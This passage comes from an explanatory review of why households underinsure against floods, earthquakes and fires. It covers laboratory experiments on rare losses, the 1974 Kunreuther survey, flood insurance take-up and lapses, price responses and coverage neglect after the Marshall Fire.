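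This result contradicts the 1977 experiment, in which nothing was at stake, but it may be consistent with the split that McClelland and colleagues found. Suppose insurance costs twice the expected loss. If everyone values cover against the likelier loss at about the expected loss, nobody buys it. If 60 of 100 people ignore the rarer loss and the other 40 would pay ten times the expected loss for cover, those 40 buy it, so more people insure against the rarer loss even though most ignore it.

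The design also removed several obstacles that homeowners face. The experimenters stated the odds and the price, so subjects did not have to find them out, and presented every gamble directly, so subjects could not overlook one. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout concluded that if people underinsure against catastrophes in real life, something other than the low probability must be partly responsible. Their experiment does not identify that other cause, and a $60 loss is a poor proxy for the loss of a house.

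Clear information may well be part of the answer. *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* describes an online experiment in which participants knew the probability of a hurricane and the damage it would do, and that neither would change between periods. Sixty-three percent of them made choices consistent with expected utility. Mankaï and colleagues found that people were willing to pay more, on average, when researchers told them the probability. Schade and colleagues, however, found higher offers when the odds were ambiguous. An ambiguous probability in an experiment still draws attention to the risk, which may be why it has a different effect from hearing nothing about the risk.

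Outside the laboratory, people often judge a risk by what has happened to them. Several experiments have shown that people who learn about rare events this way tend to give them too little weight. Someone with a 1 percent annual risk of flooding has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a flood, so most people's experience makes the risk look smaller than it is.

### Showing the risk over 30 years

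A 1 percent annual chance of a flood amounts to a 26 percent chance of at least one flood over 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage. If people ignore the annual figure because it looks too small, the 30-year figure might get their attention. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) tested this idea in six online experiments in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*.

Participants started with $95 and chose between losing 45 cents for certain and taking a 1 percent chance of losing $45, which has the same expected loss. The experimenters told half of the participants about the 1 percent chance and the other half about the 26 percent chance of at least one loss in 30 plays. In most of the experiments, participants made the choice 15 times and learned after each round whether the gamble had produced a loss, even if they had chosen the certain loss. Only about one participant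 in 100 played for real money.

| Experiment | Chose the certain loss when shown 1% | Increase when shown 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | 58.4% | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 62.2% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried over between rounds | 55.5% | 12.5 points |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone areas | 72.0% | 5.7 points |

These figures are estimates for the first round. In the plain gamble, showing people the larger number dissuaded a little over a quarter of those who would otherwise have taken the risk. But about 30 percent of participants still took it after learning that they had a 26 percent chance of a loss, which hardly anyone would consider negligible. Some must therefore have refused for another reason, such as a willingness to gamble, which loses no money on average at this price.

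The effect was smaller among residents of flood-prone areas, which is a reason not to expect too much from a real campaign. More of them bought insurance to begin with, which left fewer to persuade. That experiment also tested the 30-year figure alongside the annual one, which may have weakened its effect.

A 30-year probability could also mislead people deciding whether to buy one year of cover. Someone who compares a 26 percent chance of losing $45 with one year's payment of 45 cents will think the insurance is far cheaper than it is, because 30 years of protection would cost $13.50. Chaudhry and colleagues found that people partly allowed for this. Larger probabilities led more people to choose the certain loss, but this effect was weaker when the probability covered a longer period.

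The effect lasted for all 15 rounds, and in most conditions it did not shrink after participants saw a loss. The exception was residents of flood-prone areas. In the round right after a flood, those who had seen the 30-year figure were no more likely to insure than those who had seen the annual one. However, an effect can last through 15 rounds of an online experiment much more easily than through 15 annual renewals of a flood policy.

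## Why many households go without flood and disaster insurance

In most of these experiments, researchers told people that a risk existed and that they could insure against it. Homeowners have to find out both for themselves. In *Disaster Insurance Protection*, Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues (1978) examined how much homeowners knew about the risk and the insurance. In the spring and summer of 1974, interviewers questioned 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone parts of 13 states and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California.

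About half of the sample had flood or earthquake insurance, because the researchers wanted to compare buyers with non-buyers. Take-up outside the sample was far lower. The National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), which Congress created in 1968, sold subsidised cover for existing homes, but fewer than 275,000 homeowners bought it voluntarily in its first four years. Rapid City, South Dakota, had 29 policies in force when a flood caused $163 million of damage there in June 1972.

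### What homeowners knew in 1974

Insurance was available in every community in the survey, but more than 60 percent of uninsured homeowners did not know they could buy it for their house. One homeowner in Norristown, Pennsylvania, thought ordinary home insurance covered floods and learned from an agent after a flood that it did not. Among uninsured homeowners who knew cover was available, about a quarter could not guess its price and many others guessed too high. In flood areas, where insurance cost about $3 a year per $1,000 of cover, 36 percent of this group overestimated the price by more than $1.

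Better information about prices would probably have persuaded only a minority of uninsured homeowners to buy flood insurance. When interviewers asked uninsured homeowners in flood areas the most they would pay for it, 27 percent of those who could name a figure named more than the actual price.

Interviewers asked homeowners to judge the chance that a severe flood or earthquake would damage their home in the next year. As a guide, they showed them a card with the chances of a newborn boy living to various ages, from 1 in 2 for age 70 to 1 in 100,000 for age 108. Many of the uninsured chose 1 in 100,000 or less, though Kunreuther and his co-authors warned that some may have picked a tiny number to justify having no insurance.

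The researchers then checked whether each homeowner's choice made sense given their beliefs. They calculated a ratio, roughly the price of a dollar of cover divided by the probability of a disaster. Someone who expects to pay $3 per $1,000 of cover and thinks the annual chance of a flood is 1 in 100 has a ratio of about 0.3. Under expected utility theory, a risk-averse person should buy when the ratio is 1 or less, and hardly anyone should buy when it is above 10. The table leaves out homeowners who had to buy insurance to get a loan.

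| | Flood areas, insured | Flood areas, uninsured | California, insured | California, uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected no damage | 10% | 29% | 2% | 12% |
| Could not estimate the price or the probability | 19% | 50% | 12% | 66% |
| Ratio of 1 or less | 42% | 9% | 33% | 5% |
| Ratio between 1 and 10 | 9% | 3% | 20% | 4% |
| Ratio above 10 | 20% | 9% | 33% | 13% |

Half of the uninsured in flood areas and two-thirds of those in California could not estimate the price of insurance or the probability of a disaster, so they can hardly have compared the two. Only a small group had turned down cover that was a bargain by their own estimates. Among the insured, a fifth in flood areas and a third in California had bought cover that seemed to cost more than ten times what it was worth. Overweighting of small probabilities might explain these purchases, but so might careless answers about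 the probability.

Almost two-thirds of uninsured people in flood areas had never thought about buying flood insurance, and the most common reason for not wanting it was "I don't need it". The effort of finding out about insurance seems to have been a minor obstacle. One man had lived in Bakersfield, California, for 26 years without asking about earthquake insurance. On the morning of a group interview for the study, he telephoned his agent, who told him that cover for a $20,000 house would cost $40 a year.

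Kunreuther and his co-authors concluded that people decide in stages, in which they must first see the hazard as a problem, then look for ways to protect themselves, and only then choose whether to buy insurance. The threshold rule would stop many at the first stage. The two best predictors of having insurance were considering the hazard serious and knowing someone else who was insured. Homeowners who met both conditions were about 55 percentage points more likely to have a policy than those who met neither. But people in the most dangerous streets would be more likely both to worry and to have insured neighbours, so the figure does not show how much either factor affects purchases.

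### Buying after a flood and dropping the policy later

A flood makes the hazard hard to ignore. Plainfield, New Jersey, flooded in early August 1973, and residents bought 220 of that year's 329 flood insurance policies in August and September. In nearby Cranford, residents bought 263 of the year's 416 policies in the two months after the flood.

Many households that buy flood insurance later drop it. Kunreuther argues in *People Get Ready* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2011) that homeowners treat insurance as an investment, buying it after a disaster and cancelling a few years later because they have not collected anything. An analysis of all new National Flood Insurance Program policies from 2001 to 2009 found that 74 percent were still in force after one year and only 36 percent after five. Most of the lapses were not due to people moving house, and the lapse rate was similar in high-risk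 and low-risk areas.

Few households have a flood within five years, so most buyers who judge a policy by what it has paid them will be disappointed. This only partly explains when buyers dropped their policies. About a quarter did so within a year, too soon to have grown tired of a long period without a flood, and the rate then slowed. Some may have bought a policy only to satisfy a mortgage lender and let it lapse when nobody checked.

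### Who has flood insurance now

Since 1973, federal law has required owners with federally backed mortgages to buy flood insurance if their property is in a special flood hazard area, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency has mapped as having at least a 1 percent chance of flooding each year. *Flood Insurance*, published by the Government Accountability Office in October 2026, estimates that 43 percent of properties inside these areas have flood insurance, compared with 2 percent outside them. It also reports that the number of National Flood Insurance Program policies fell from 5.5 million in 2010 to 4.5 million in 2026, although private insurers have taken over some of the business and sold 14 percent of all flood policies in 2025.

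GAO considers the mortgage rule the main reason people buy flood insurance. The gap between 43 and 2 percent probably overstates the rule's effect, because homes inside the zones also tend to face more risk and their owners are more likely to have heard about it. Some owners who are required to have insurance still go without it. After a 1998 flood in northern Vermont, FEMA found that 84 percent of homeowners in flood-prone areas were uninsured, and 45 percent of those were supposed to have insurance. The maps also omit many high-risk places, especially where heavy rain is the main threat. GAO counts about 13 million high-risk properties outside the zones.

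### High probabilities and low damage in New York

After Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, Wouter Botzen, Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan surveyed residents of New York City's floodplain and found that they tended to overestimate the probability of a flood but underestimate the damage it would do. The threshold rule implies instead that people without insurance think a flood is too unlikely to matter.

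Underestimating the damage can make insurance look like a bad deal even to someone who overestimates the chance of a flood. If a house has a 1 percent chance each year of $100,000 in flood damage, its expected loss is $1,000 a year. An owner who believes the chance is 2 percent but the damage would be only $20,000 will put the expected loss at $400 and may reject a fairly priced policy. She will also see less need for insurance, because a $20,000 loss is much easier to recover from.

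A probability threshold may still have mattered before Sandy, since the memory of the storm could have raised people's estimates. Homeowners also do not always underestimate damage. In 1974, more than 60 percent of uninsured Californians expected a severe earthquake to do over $10,000 of damage to their home, which Kunreuther and his co-authors considered too high for the wood-frame houses that most of them owned.

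### Households that buy almost everything on offer

People who do buy flood insurance tend to buy a lot of it. In *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (2017), Collier, Schwartz and colleagues studied 103,080 NFIP choices by households in mapped flood zones outside coastal storm-surge areas. Each household chose one of six deductibles, from $500 to $5,000, and a coverage limit of up to $250,000. More than 94 percent took one of the two lowest deductibles, and 77 percent chose a limit at least as high as the cost of rebuilding their home.

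The economists estimate that 97 percent of these households paid more for their cover than its expected value. Mossin's theorem implies that they should therefore have left part of the loss uninsured. Risk aversion alone would explain the median household's choices only if its coefficient of relative risk aversion were 108 for the deductible and at least 112 for the limit, far above the usual range. Expected utility theory therefore fails to explain insurance choices for large losses as well as for the small ones that Sydnor studied.

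Probability distortion makes these choices much easier to explain. The median household had a 1.33 percent chance of a flood each year, but chose its deductible as if the chance were 10 percent and its coverage limit as if it were 3.3 percent. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weighting function turns 1.33 percent into about 4.8 percent. Combined with the rest of their theory, it correctly predicts 56 percent of the deductibles but underestimates the limits by an average of 16 percent of the rebuilding cost.

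The two estimates are hard to explain with one weighting function, because such a function assigns a single weight to each probability. The same household facing the same flood seems to have given its probability a third as much weight when choosing the limit as when choosing the deductible. Many buyers may have followed rules of thumb, such as taking a low deductible and insuring the house for what it would cost to rebuild. The NFIP gives applicants an estimate of that cost, and an agent may suggest it as the limit.

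These results also describe only people who bought a policy. Suppose 43 of 100 households in a flood zone are insured, and 77 percent of those have full cover. Then 33 households are fully covered, 10 are partly covered and 57 have nothing. An economist who sees only the 43 insured households will conclude that people greatly overweight the risk of a flood. Coverage across all 100 households looks more like the bimodal bids in the laboratory.

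Some of the 43 did not choose freely, either. All the households in the main sample lived where the mortgage rule applies, so a lender could require a policy large enough to protect its loan. Collier and colleagues also looked at homes with less than a 1 percent annual risk, where the purchase rules differ, and concluded that the programme's features did not seem to explain their results. But so few people insure in low-risk areas that those who do may be unusually cautious.

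### Is the price too high?

Many homeowners don't buy flood insurance even when it costs less than the payouts they can expect from it. Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, linked data on houses, policies and claims in 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states from 2001 to 2017. In high-risk zones, premiums averaged about two-thirds of the payouts homeowners could expect, yet more than 40 percent of homeowners were uninsured.

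Wagner estimated what people would pay for flood insurance by studying price rises that Congress imposed in 2012 and 2014. The increases applied to older houses in high-risk zones, built before builders had to raise new houses above the expected flood level. Wagner compared purchases for older and newer houses before and after the changes and found that a 10 percent price increase reduced purchases by about 2.5 percent. Wagner estimated that only about half of homeowners would pay a premium equal to their expected payout, far fewer than Mossin's theorem predicts.

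Price therefore matters, but modest discounts would not insure everyone. If the same response held for much larger price changes, premiums would have to fall by about 80 percent to raise take-up from 60 to 90 percent. ABC News' *Millions who need flood insurance the most don't have it* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, states that the number of NFIP policies fell by roughly 500,000 in five years and names higher prices as a big factor.

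Wagner's figures seem to conflict with those of Collier and colleagues, who estimated that nearly all the households they studied paid more than their cover was worth. But Wagner's sample covered only coastal states and included the years of Hurricanes Sandy and Harvey, while Collier and colleagues left out areas exposed to storm surge and studied policies from before both storms. A few disastrous years account for much of what flood insurance pays out, so estimates of its value depend heavily on which years and places are included. Inland homeowners may have better reason than coastal ones to turn down a policy.

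Wagner also tested whether people bought insurance because they privately knew their house was riskier than the insurer thought, and found little sign that they did. Owners of raised houses were less likely to buy, but this isn't private knowledge, since anyone can see whether a house is raised. Wagner argues that mistakes such as underestimating the risk of a flood are an important reason for the low demand. She infers this partly by ruling out other explanations, because purchase records do not show what households believed.

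The right policy depends on why households go without insurance. If people's purchases reflect what insurance is worth to them, charging them the full cost would make society better off. If people undervalue it by mistake, Wagner calculates that higher prices would do harm but enforcing the requirement to buy insurance would help.

### Cash, disaster aid and wrong beliefs

Some households cannot easily afford premiums. In a group interview for the 1974 study, one worker said that most people lived "from payday to payday" and could not suddenly find $200 for a premium. Areas with high flood risk and few policies tend to be poorer, the Associated Press reports. According to a December 2025 study cited in Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis*, recent price increases sharply reduced take-up in lower-income communities.

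A shortage of cash is unlikely to be the main reason, though. Income made only a small difference to whether homeowners in the 1974 survey had insurance, once the researchers allowed for other factors, and Wagner found that limited access to credit seemed to matter less than mistakes about risk. A shortage of cash also cannot explain why anyone would pay an extra $100 a year for a low deductible on ordinary home insurance but go without flood cover. However, none of these studies followed the same households across both choices, so those who overpay for low deductibles may be largely different people from those who skip flood insurance.

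Disaster aid could make insurance seem unnecessary. Kunreuther argued in 2011 that each generous relief programme leads people to expect more help next time. The 1974 survey was a good test of this idea because the government had been unusually generous after Tropical Storm Agnes two years earlier, writing off the first $5,000 of each disaster loan and charging 1 percent interest on the rest. Interviewers gave homeowners a list of possible sources of money after a disaster, including federal aid. About three-quarters of uninsured homeowners who expected damage of $10,000 or less expected no federal money, as did most of those who expected greater damage. Congress had ended the write-offs by then, but the researchers doubted that many people had thought at all about how they would recover.

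Expectations of aid may have changed since then. GAO now lists overestimating federal aid among the reasons people go without insurance. According to GAO's *As Flood Risks Increase, Most Americans Still Don't Have Insurance for It* (2026), FEMA's disaster assistance averaged $3,500 per homeowner over the past decade, while NFIP claims averaged $88,700. The two averages cover different households with different amounts of damage, but someone who counts on aid to rebuild a house will probably receive far less than they need. Even so, Wagner found that the prospect of public aid, like limited credit, seemed to explain less of the lack of insurance than mistakes about risk did.

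GAO reports that many people also mistakenly think their home insurance covers floods, as the homeowner in Norristown did. This misconception has lasted for half a century. People who hold it may see no reason to buy a second policy, even if they judge the probability of a flood correctly and care a great deal about the damage. Their choice can be explained without probability weighting or a threshold.

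### Policies with too low a limit

Even households with insurance may not have enough coverage to rebuild. In December 2021, the Marshall Fire burned through suburbs between Denver and Boulder, Colorado. Cookson, Gallagher and Mulder (2024), in *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance*, examined the home insurance of 4,859 affected policyholders across 24 insurers. They estimate that 74 percent had a coverage limit below the cost of rebuilding their home, and that 36 percent had a limit below three-quarters of that cost.

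The sharp rise in building costs after the fire explains only part of the shortfall in coverage. Long-standing policies fell no further short than new ones, so customers had not simply let old limits go out of date. Higher-income households did better than others, but most of them were underinsured too. The best predictor of a customer's shortfall was their choice of insurer. Insurers estimate rebuilding costs in different ways and use these estimates as the suggested limits in their quotes.

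Cookson and his co-authors argue that buyers compare the premiums on these quotes without fully allowing for the different limits, a habit they call coverage neglect. Suppose one insurer quotes $2,400 a year for a limit of $600,000 and another quotes $2,200 for $500,000. The second premium is lower, but the second insurer charges $4.40 per $1,000 of cover and the first charges $4.00. A buyer who wants $500,000 of cover would do better to ask the first insurer for that limit, which would cost $2,000 at the same rate.

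The economists used this difference to test whether people chose low limits on purpose. A buyer who had settled on an amount of cover would look for the lowest price for it. Instead, customers tended to choose insurers with low headline premiums, even when the premium was low because the limit was low. They were somewhat less likely to choose insurers with a low price per dollar of cover. The economists estimate that the average homeowner would be $290 a year better off if they compared quotes properly.

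Low limits also seem to have slowed rebuilding. Among households whose homes the fire destroyed, each extra 10 percentage points of underinsurance reduced the chance of applying for a rebuilding permit within a year by 4 percentage points. Underinsured owners were also more likely to sell. People who cared less about their homes might have chosen less cover, so Cookson and his co-authors compared customers of insurers that tended to sell low limits with those of insurers that tended to sell high ones. The comparison could still mislead if insurers that sell low limits are also slower or less generous in paying claims.

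These homeowners had all bought insurance against fire, so they probably had not dismissed the risk. Overweighting does not explain their low limits either, because someone who exaggerates the chance of losing a house should want more cover. In Collier and colleagues' sample of NFIP buyers, by contrast, 77 percent insured fully, which suggests that the way insurers present a limit can matter as much as how buyers feel about the risk. NFIP applicants saw an estimate of their rebuilding cost and paid prices based on a single set of rules, while Colorado's homeowners had to compare insurers that gave different estimates.

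Sometimes a buyer cannot get a high enough coverage limit at any price. In his foreword to the 1978 book, Kenneth Arrow recalled buying medical insurance and being astonished that it paid at most $15,000 a year. He would have paid several times the fair premium for protection against a ruinous bill, but the insurer did not offer it, and few other customers seemed to want it. The NFIP's limit for a house is still $250,000, little more than half the median sale price of an American home. That price includes the land, which a flood rarely destroys, so the limit would still cover the cost of rebuilding many homes that sell for less than the median. Owners of houses that cost more than $250,000 to rebuild must buy additional coverage from private insurers or remain underinsured.
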